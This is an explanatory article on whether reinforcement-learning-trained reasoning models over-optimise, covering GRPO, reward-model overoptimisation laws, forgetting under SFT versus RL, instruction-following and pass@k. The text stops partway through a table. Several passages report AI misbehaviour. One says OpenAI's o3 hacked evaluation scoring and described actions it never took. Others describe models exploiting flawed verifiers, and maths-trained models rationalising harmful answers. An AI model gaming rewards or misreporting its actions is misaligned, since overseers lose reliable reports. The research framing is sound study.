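# Do reasoning models over-optimise for narrow goals? The evidence on generality, brittleness and hallucination

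## What are reasoning models, and what does it mean to over-optimise them?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. In this intermediate text, it sets up the problem, tries an approach, checks the result and often starts again. It differs from an ordinary chatbot mostly because of a late stage of training that uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers take most of the problems from mathematics and programming because a program can grade the attempts.

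The gains on such problems are large. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek took a model that had not been fine-tuned and used reinforcement learning alone to raise its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers disagree about the side effects. Training this heavily on checkable answers might make a model worse at whatever was not checked during training, good only at problems that resemble its training problems, or more likely to state falsehoods. People often call all of these "over-optimisation", but the term has a narrower technical meaning that predates reasoning models.

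### From base model to reasoning model

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The text included a good deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this exposure let the base model produce plausible attempts at a solution, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

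Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example answers, which it learns to imitate. When the examples come from a stronger model, researchers call this distillation. DeepSeek distilled several small reasoning models by training them on the outputs of its large one.

The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining, introduced the name. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It then optimises the language model against the reward model's score. *Tulu 3* kept that objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training set had only about 30,000 prompts, drawn from two collections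 of maths problems and a set of instructions whose constraints a program can test.

In practice, developers interleave these stages. DeepSeek built R1 with SFT on a few thousand conversational examples, then RLVR, then SFT again on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 of those were reasoning solutions sampled from the model and filtered for correctness. A second round of reinforcement learning then mixed checkable rewards with learned ones for helpfulness and harmlessness. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) call SFT followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe in their survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. So "reasoning model" does not mean the same thing as "model trained by RLVR", and any stage could have introduced a flaw found in the finished model.

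### One step of GRPO

The most common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it with a learned reward model as the grader, while *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, PPO, for RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based rewards.

In each step, the current model samples a group of answers to a question from the training set, 16 in R1's case and 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. The grader gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then computes each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

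Suppose two answers in a group of eight are right. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of roughly +1.73, and each wrong one roughly −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to their advantages. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the model, and a penalty usually discourages drift from a reference model.

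PPO needs a second large network to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves memory but makes the training signal depend entirely on comparison within the group. That is why, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt. If all eight answers had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. This can be a serious problem in practice. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a training run, rewarded only on final outcomes, in which 137 of 150 steps produced no training signal.

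When the grade depends only on the outcome, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a muddled or false step in a correct answer as much as the sound steps around it. The grade also doesn't depend on variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model that always writes one correct answer scores the same as one that keeps the base model's full spread of correct answers.

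### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training past the point where raising the measured reward still improves performance on what the developers wanted. The idea comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also give a stricter definition, which covers only cases where raising the measured reward makes the true reward fall, not those where the true reward plateaus.

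The standard measurement of over-optimisation dates from October 2022, before today's reasoning models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track the true reward while optimising a language model against an imperfect proxy for it. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both the gold and proxy scores throughout.

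They also measured how much optimising had taken place, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimised model from the starting one. To compute it, one takes answers written by the optimised model, divides the probability that model gives each answer by the probability the starting model gives it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and grows as the optimised model writes more answers that the starting model would seldom have written. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, which behaves more like an ordinary distance.

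The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training of the language model: draw n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The true reward then followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where a is the gain per unit of distance at the outset and b the rate at which that gain erodes. Suppose, as an invented case, that a = 1 and b = 0.1. True reward climbs to 2.5 at d = 5. Beyond that it falls, and at d = 10 it is back to zero, so that all the optimising has produced answers no better than those it started from. The proxy score, meanwhile, can keep rising.

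Those distances are only illustrative. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the paper's largest experiment, with 60,000 samples, reached a divergence of about 10, or d ≈ 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per question. But the formula worked well within the tested range. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and their later experiment with 60,000 samples confirmed it.

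For reinforcement learning they fitted a different curve,

R(d) = d(a − b·log d),

which also rises and then falls, but bends much more gently. The coefficients do not carry over between the two formulas (a = 1 and b = 0.1 would put the peak here at d ≈ 8,100), and the authors warn that this one probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. Reinforcement learning also used up far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect. So d is useful for following one method along its course and a poor way to say which of two methods has optimised harder.

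Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the optimised model drifting into answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Part of a proxy's error is also noise, so selecting for high scores selects partly for lucky noise, but on simple assumptions this slows the gain in true reward without reversing it. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the effect. A penalty on KL divergence acted like stopping the run earlier and did not improve the trade-off, although Gao and colleagues thought this finding might be sensitive to their settings.

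Later work has broadly upheld the shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm deserves no special reverence. Aouad and colleagues asked how far more preference data raises the peak. Their answer is: slowly. The best attainable true reward followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, increases that quantity by only about 40%. (A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well.)

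In all this work, the reward comes, explicitly or implicitly, from a model of somebody's preferences. This limits how far the results apply to reasoning models, because the curves don't determine a or b when the reward comes from a program that checks, for example, whether an answer is 42.

### What is left to over-optimise when a program does the grading

DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit learned rewards in long training runs. It did use learned, preference-based rewards in R1's last training stage, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. A verifier that is never wrong about the answer might seem to prevent such exploitation.

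Using a real checker removes one source of over-optimisation, but the checker can still pass answers it should fail, and a model can learn to earn reward that way. Even a perfect checker grades only a finite set of training problems, while developers want a model that solves new ones. Gao and colleagues note that ordinary overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on the training sample as the proxy. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports an RLVR run on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Late in training, the reward on training problems kept improving while the reward on validation problems diverged from it. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a run with no KL penalty in which validation performance declined as training proceeded. People also ask language models to do many other kinds of task,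 which the checker never grades.

Nathan Lambert, who helped to introduce RLVR, argued in April 2025 that the method brings its own kind of over-optimisation. His Interconnects essay *OpenAI's o3* discusses a then-new reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to use tools such as web search as well as to get maths and code right. Lambert describes three eras of over-optimisation. In the first, reinforcement learning was used to control simulated bodies, and models exploited brittle simulators. A "half-cheetah" that should have learned to run, for example, maximised its speed by turning cartwheels. With RLHF the weak point was the reward function, and models optimised too far against it ended up repeating random tokens. With RLVR, he writes, over-optimisation "makes our models super effective and even weirder". His evidence is that o3 put an invalid dash character in a piece of code, tended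 to hack the scoring of evaluations and, as the research group Transluce found, described actions it had never taken. In his account, over-optimisation harms the model's language and its ability to explain itself, but not its outcomes.

This is a commentator's tentative interpretation. Lambert was guessing at OpenAI's rewards from the outside, and he qualified with a "maybe" his suggestion that the model invented actions because the grader sometimes accepted a fake tool call as a real one. The Interconnects essay also does not compare o3 with an otherwise identical model that had less reinforcement learning, so the oddities might have some other cause. If outcomes do stay intact, the true reward has not fallen, so by the strict definition no over-optimisation has occurred. The label fits only if the model's developers also wanted intelligible language and honest reports of what it did. They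 presumably did, but in that case the outcomes are not intact.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The complaint that reasoning models are over-optimised bundles together four different claims.

- *Loss of other abilities.* Training on maths and code makes the model worse at other work, such as writing or following instructions.
- *Narrowing.* Within maths or code, the model ends up with fewer ways of reaching a solution. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.
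- *Brittleness.* Performance drops sharply after a change to the task that should not matter, or that a competent solver would handle.
- *Hallucination.* The model presents more false or unsupported statements as fact.

Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose a base model solves a problem by four routes, equally often, and training leaves only one of them. The model has narrowed, but its accuracy on the problem hasn't dropped, and the
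change doesn't show whether its prose or its knowledge of dates has been affected. The KL divergence, measured as above, is a modest 1.4. Measured in the opposite direction, averaging over the answers the base model writes, it would be infinite, because the trained model never uses three of the base model's routes. *ARMOR* found a milder version of this asymmetry in real runs, where a stronger KL penalty drastically reduced the usual divergence but reduced the opposite one much more slowly. Similarly, a model might invent more facts about obscure people because its reward gave no credit for declining to answer, without getting worse at mathematics.

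The research literature also divides along these lines, and the suspected training stage differs from one claim to the next. Hu and colleagues contrast studies finding that RLVR only concentrates abilities the base model already had with one finding that it produces solutions the base model lacked. They also report that SFT harms performance on tasks unlike the training data and that reinforcement learning partly repairs the damage. One group found that a full pipeline of SFT and RLVR lowers hallucination, while another found that reinforcement learning often raises it, even after SFT.

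### What a test has to hold fixed

To tell whether reinforcement learning makes a model hallucinate more or write worse, researchers need to compare training runs that start from the same base model. Released models usually differ in their pretraining data, their fine-tuning examples and much else, so comparing two of them can't establish that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

Whether reasoning training appears to raise or lower R1's factual recall depends on which two checkpoints one compares. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished model correctly answered 30.1% of SimpleQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model from the same base. During training, R1's score was 17.8% after the first SFT stage, 28.2% after the first reinforcement learning stage, 24.9% after the second SFT stage, and 30.1% at the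 end.

The test also has to use tasks the model did not train on, and it matters how much they differ from the training tasks. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO on questions related to two English maths benchmarks and reported improvement on every benchmark in its evaluation, including Chinese ones it classed as out-of-domain. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of two datasets. However, all the benchmarks were mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether the model got worse at other kinds of task.

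Finally, researchers have to measure true reward during optimisation, as well as before and after. In the invented best-of-n case above, true reward is zero at both d = 0 and d = 10, so a before-and-after comparison would show no change. The *Tulu 3* team evaluated its final runs every 40 to 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on a development set. Because developers can select checkpoints this way, a released model may be near the peak of its curve and show little over-optimisation, even if the training method readily produces it.

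*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* comes close to an ideal test of over-optimisation. Its experiments trained the same model, from the same SFT starting point, against an exact verifier and against deliberately degraded ones, and used the exact verifier to score every attempt. The model's starting score on held-out items was 0.731. After 150 steps against the exact verifier, it averaged 0.871 over two runs. Against one of the degraded verifiers, the measured reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Since only the grader differed, it must account for most of that divergence. The evidence that the true score fell below its starting point is weaker, because the drop was only 0.064 on 96 test items and the two runs against the exact verifier differed by 0.067.

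## Does training on maths and code cost a model its other abilities?

Complaints that reasoning models are narrow often treat a smaller gain as if it were a loss. If a model trained on maths gains 30 points in maths and 5 in coding, it has improved less at coding, but it has still improved at both. A fall in its coding score would be a loss. When training on a new task overwrites abilities a model already had, researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

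### A survey of released models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared over 20 open-weight reasoning models with the models they were built from. They used twelve benchmarks in three groups of four. The first group tested maths. The second, which they called "other reasoning", covered coding, graduate-level science, planning and healthcare exams. The third, "non-reasoning", covered answering questions about a passage (CoQA), following instructions where a program can check whether the model complied (IFEval), telling factual content from hallucinated content (HaluEval), and common sense about time (MC-TACO).

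Because the models had improved at maths by very different amounts, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. For each benchmark they took the relative gain, (new score − old score) / old score, and averaged these gains within each group. The index for a group is then

TI = 100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in maths).

A model that improves by 40% in maths and by 10% on the other reasoning tasks has an index of 25 for those tasks. If maths improved, an index between 0 and 100 means the model improved less on the other tasks than in maths, and a negative index means it got worse on them on average.

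The paper lists the index for nine models trained by SFT and six trained by RL. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3. Five of the six RL models had a positive index, and the exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8. The SFT models did better on the other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine improved, though usually by much less than in maths.

The survey has a serious confound, however. Seven of the nine SFT models started from an instruction-tuned model, while all six RL models started from a base model. Most of the SFT models therefore had more instruction-following ability to lose and less to gain. One pair avoids this problem because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight base model from Alibaba. The SFT model scored −56.6 and the RL model scored +38.9.

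### The same problems, learned in two ways

Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base using only maths data, a set of 47,000 problems. They trained one copy with GRPO for 140 steps, rewarding correct final answers and applying no KL penalty. They trained two other copies with SFT on solutions to the same problems written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only the solutions that reached the right answer. One SFT copy learned from solutions with long chains of thought and the other from solutions without them, each for one and a half passes through the data.

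| Accuracy (%) | Base model | SFT, long chains of thought | SFT, no long chains | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
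| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting hallucinations) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on all eight tests outside maths, although on IFEval it barely moved. This is direct evidence against the simple claim that reinforcement learning on maths makes a model narrow. The SFT model with long chains of thought got worse on six of the eight. Its average on the other reasoning tasks still rose, from 30.2 to 45.3, but planning accounts for most of that rise and coding fell by almost 8 points. On the non-reasoning tasks its average fell from 45.7 to 21.1, which is a real loss. (The RL model's average on the other reasoning tasks is 51.0. The paper prints 60.0, which does not match its own four scores.)

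These raw scores are a better guide than the index. The SFT model without long chains averaged 29.0 on the non-reasoning tasks, against 21.1 for the one with them, yet its index is far worse, at −250 against −41. This is because the index divides its losses by its improvement at maths, which was very small. The RL model's index of +29 has a similar weakness, because about seven eighths of it comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10.

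Some of the lowest scores probably don't measure knowledge. HaluEval requires a choice between two options, so guessing would score far above the SFT model's 2.3%. The model more likely wrote something the scoring program could not read as an answer. That is still a failure, but a different one from losing the ability to recognise a false statement.

### Why reinforcement learning might disturb a model less

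The usual explanation is that SFT raises the probability of whatever the teacher wrote, including text the model would almost never have produced, while RL reinforces answers the model has just sampled. RL therefore mostly changes how often the model gives answers that were already fairly likely.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses a toy task to compare how far RL and SFT move a model. A small network sees a handwritten digit and is correct if it names any digit of the same parity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for an image of a 4 the network starts out answering 4 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.2 and 7 with probability 0.2. RL can reach perfect accuracy by removing the 7 and scaling up the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the starting network, averaged over the trained network's answers, is then 0.22. If the SFT labels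 happen to be 8 for every even digit, the network has to move all its probability to 8, and the divergence is 1.61. Both trained networks always get the parity right, but the SFT network has moved much further from the starting network.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved a version of this for rewards that are either 0 or 1. They showed that policy-gradient RL converges to the model closest to the starting model among those that earn full reward. The proof assumes that the set of possible models is convex, which is generally not true for neural networks, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

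In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on maths, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained dozens of versions with SFT and with GRPO, again without a KL penalty, to compare the two methods at equal accuracy on the new task. They then measured what each version had forgotten on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval and a coding test. The GRPO versions' scores on these benchmarks stayed almost level as they learned the new task, while the SFT versions' scores fell as they improved, most steeply when the new task was maths.

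The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task and averaged over the starting model's answers. In the toy task, where forgetting meant losing accuracy at recognising items of clothing, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve. In the language models, it explained 71%. The size of the change in the network's weights was a much weaker predictor, explaining between 34% and 58% of the variation in the toy task.

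Two further experiments suggest that distance from the starting model affects forgetting more than the choice of algorithm does. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the network least. When they used those labels for SFT, the network forgot less than it did with RL. They also separated two features of RL that SFT lacks, sampling the model's own answers and learning from wrong ones. An algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that learned from another model's right and wrong answers behaved like SFT.

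*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO shifted models less than SFT did and caused less forgetting on other tasks, but the link between KL divergence and forgetting looks weaker in its results. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, which on a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The evidence that RL causes less forgetting than ordinary SFT is therefore stronger than the evidence that KL divergence explains why.

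Huan and colleagues' own models fit the explanation. On IFEval prompts, the SFT model without long chains diverged from the base model by 0.283 and the RL model by 0.019. The researchers also had the models write a resignation email and counted the tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. An RL model's email had 14 such tokens and an SFT model's had 158. The SFT model's extra tokens included "Hmm", "Alternatively" and several instances of "Wait", which it had learned from maths solutions and which served no purpose in an email.

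### How much of the SFT deficit comes from the recipe?

Two papers from 2026 argue that earlier comparisons put SFT at a disadvantage. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from the same base model as Huan and colleagues and trained it on solutions from the same teacher, covering about 20,000 maths problems. After one pass through the data, maths had improved a great deal and instruction-following had got worse, as in earlier studies. Over eight passes, coding, science and instruction-following scores typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's.

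They also varied the training data. The table gives scores for Qwen3-14B-Base at the end of the eight passes.

| Training data for SFT | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths, long chains of thought | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions with the chains removed | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| The same problems, short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
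| Countdown, an arithmetic game, long chains of thought | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on poor solutions made the model worse at everything in the table, including maths. Training on long chains of thought from an arithmetic game, which contain almost no mathematical knowledge, raised the coding score by 6 points and the science score by 9. This suggests that part of what transfers is a way of working, such as checking results and backing out of dead ends. The best data for instruction-following contained no long chains of thought.

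Repetition mattered as well as the amount of training. With the number of update steps held at 640, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024 and 63.4% on IFEval, compared with 48.0% and 59.8% for a single pass through 20,000 examples. But when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, never reduced it and ran sixteen passes, all scores fell, including those for maths. This is over-optimisation in the loose sense, and it came from SFT with no reward involved.

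The recovery also depends on the model. Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse on every benchmark, and produced long answers without matching accuracy. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model than Qwen3-14B, improved from 53.7% to 80.3% on MATH500 but ended at 46.9% on IFEval, below its starting score of 51.1%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the KL divergence account, because eight passes presumably move a model further from its starting point than one and so should make it forget more. The two groups may have measured different things. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether an instruction-tuned model keeps its existing abilities, whereas Ren and colleagues started from base models, which had more to learn. Learning to reason carefully could raise a model's score even while its older abilities erode.

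The other challenge concerns how much data each method gets. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually trains on several attempts at each problem, while SFT trains on one solution. With eight attempts per problem, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem scored lower than RL. Giving SFT as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, closed most of the gap, and adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match RL's total closed the rest.

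The source of the solutions mattered too. With one solution per problem, the best mixture took 70% from an RL-trained copy of the same model and 30% from the stronger Qwen3-14B. With the full number of attempts, the best split was 90% to 10%, and SFT on that mixture generalised better than RL did. This weakens the idea that imitation is inherently narrow. It also supports the closeness explanation, since most of the solutions in the best mixtures came from a copy of the model being trained. But producing those solutions required RL, so the method doesn't remove the need for it.

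Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), however, treat the contrast between SFT and RL as real in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* and look for its cause inside the network. They trained two base models with each method on identical data. Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after RL. They then compared the models using a sparse crosscoder, which describes the internal activity of several models with one shared list of features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL made smaller changes and left most of the base model's features in place.

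Shi and colleagues next took questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and identified the features that were more active in the RL model on every task. Switching these features off made the RL model generalise worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved its scores, even on tasks the team hadn't used to find them. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but it doesn't show what the features do. Before RL, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, no better than chance with five options per question, and RL raised its score to 50.5%. Maths training is unlikely to have supplied that much everyday knowledge. RL may have taught the model to state an answer in a usable form, which would help on any test.

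The same caution applies to the other papers. Hou and colleagues' base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing would score on a ten-option exam. RL raised its score to 45.7%, while SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions lowered it to 1.1%. Ren and colleagues scored Qwen3-14B-Base at 54.7% on HaluEval, compared with 35.7% in Huan and colleagues' tests. SFT on maths with long chains raised Ren and colleagues' score to 72.8%, whereas Huan and colleagues' score fell to 2.3% after SFT on maths. Some of the forgetting and some of the transfer must come from the training recipe and the scoring, because the results differ so much for the same model on the same benchmark.

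Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, found that RL kept skills such as calculation and fact retrieval more evenly balanced, while SFT improved a few skills and pushed others below the baseline. They followed Huan and colleagues' training setup, and the two papers share an author, so this study is more a closer look at the same contrast than an independent replication.

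Huan et al. and Shi et al. attribute the losses to SFT itself, while Ren et al. and Hou et al. attribute much of them to short training, weak data or too few examples. When Ren et al. matched SFT and GRPO on problems, batch size and number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better overall, because the two runs used different amounts of computation. These findings about SFT don't support the claim that RL makes a model narrow. In the controlled runs of Huan et al., Hou et al. and Shi et al., general scores stayed level or rose after RL on maths, with only small exceptions.

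### Following instructions

The best evidence that RL causes a real loss concerns instruction-following. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems that each come with one to three extra instructions, such as answering without commas. A program checks whether the model obeyed all of them. The best of 23 released reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, did so on 50.7% of the problems. That score is poor, but it doesn't show that training made the model worse at following instructions.

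Fu and colleagues trained four base models themselves. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B followed all the instructions on 67 of the 420 problems. This fell to 33 after SFT on long solutions, and to 32 after SFT followed by RL. With RL applied directly to the base model, it fell to 44, while average maths accuracy rose from 13.6% to 28.4%. The drop from 67 to 44 is larger than chance would usually produce. In the other three base models, RL alone lowered the count by between two and eight problems. Each of these drops is small enough to be noise, although the count fell in all three models.

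Fu and colleagues removed most of the loss in instruction-following with a small change to the reward, a bonus of 0.1 for using the markers that separate the reasoning from the final answer. With the bonus, Qwen2.5-7B followed the instructions on 61 problems but lost some maths accuracy (24.8%).

Answer length seems to be part of the cause. In another experiment, the researchers continued RL on a small distilled model with different limits on answer length. The count rose from 72 problems to 80 with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and fell to 60 with a limit of about 8,000. Maths accuracy moved in the opposite direction, falling from 36.1% to 28.7% with the short limit and rising to 39.8% with the long one.

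These models have not necessarily lost the ability to follow instructions. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction at the end of the chain of thought, Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score rose from 43.8% to 59.3% with no further training, though its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which covers 15 models including some ordinary chatbots, reports that explicit reasoning before an answer can make a model follow instructions less well. So a reasoning model may do worse than its predecessor partly because it writes so much between reading the instruction and answering.

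*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as which language to reason in, and found that even the best open model it tested complied less than 25% of the time. It did not compare the models with their versions from before reasoning training, so it does not show whether that training made them worse at following such instructions.

### Losses that better training does not remove

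With Ren and colleagues' improved recipe for SFT, all three models they tested became more willing to answer harmful requests after training on maths with long chains of thought. Training on the same solutions without the chains had a much smaller effect. After long-chain training, 67.3% of responses to such requests contained a rationalisation such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31.0% after training without the chains and 6.3% in the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and that its own refusal had become one of them. If so, the training generalised well beyond maths, but in an unwanted way.

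Training can also weaken one ability while improving another. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model whose SFT taught it only to find counterexamples to false theorems. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its recognition of true theorems fell from 0.27 to 0. RL with a reward that treated abstention differently then raised that recognition to 0.66, even though the training data contained no true theorems. General damage to the network is an unlikely explanation for a drop that a change of reward could fully reverse.

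RL also weakens some abilities. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that open reasoning models had become worse at core abilities such as visual perception and staying faithful to a source. They explain that the standard KL penalty may not prevent this because it is calculated on prompts from the current task, so it limits drift there but doesn't guarantee how the model will behave elsewhere. Their remedy mixes general tasks back into training and adjusts the weight of each objective as training proceeds. In experiments with two vision-language models, it preserved general abilities and improved reasoning.

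*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes models trained by RL on one domain after another. It predicts forgetting when the reward in a new domain conflicts sharply with an earlier one, for example by favouring detailed working where the earlier reward favoured brevity, and particularly when the two domains have similar prompts. This may explain why RL on maths left IFEval scores unchanged for Huan and colleagues but lowered MathIF scores for Fu and colleagues. IFEval consists of everyday requests, while MathIF attaches its instructions to maths problems, the kind of prompt on which training had rewarded only the answer.

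## Does the training narrow the range of solutions a model can find?

Reinforcement learning on maths can leave a model's other abilities intact and still reduce the number of maths problems it can solve at all. Grading one answer per problem would miss this, because a model that solves a problem once in fifty tries looks much like one that never solves it. Researchers therefore sample many answers to each problem and compute pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct.

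### How pass@k works

Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew a larger number of answers, n, and counted the c correct ones. They then calculated the chance that a random subset of k would include at least one of those:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of subsets that contain only wrong answers. If one of ten answers is right, 126 of the 252 possible subsets of five contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 41%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the mean over its problems.

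Suppose a test has only two problems. A base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 16%. With 256 answers per problem, it is almost certain to solve A and has a 99.4% chance of solving B, so its pass@256 is about 99.7%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model scores higher with up to six answers per problem, and the base model scores higher with seven or more.

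### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a version that other researchers had trained by RLVR without SFT first. They also tested two coding models and one that reads images, all three of which had started from fine-tuned models.

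The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on all six maths benchmarks once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The trend was the same for coding and visual reasoning.

Yue and colleagues then checked which problems the base and trained 7-billion-parameter models had each solved at least once. With 1,024 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, both models solved 19, the base model alone solved another four, and the trained model alone solved none. With 128 answers to each problem in MATH500, the base model alone solved 18 and the trained model alone solved five. The base model also solved those five when given 1,024 attempts at each. The paper doesn't report giving the trained model extra attempts at the other 18, so the comparison behind its claim that the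 problems the trained model can solve are nearly a subset of those the base model can solve slightly favours the base model.

The clearest evidence comes from the team's own training run, in which they tracked both scores over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and held back 821 similar ones.

| Score (%) | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
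|---|---|---|---|---|
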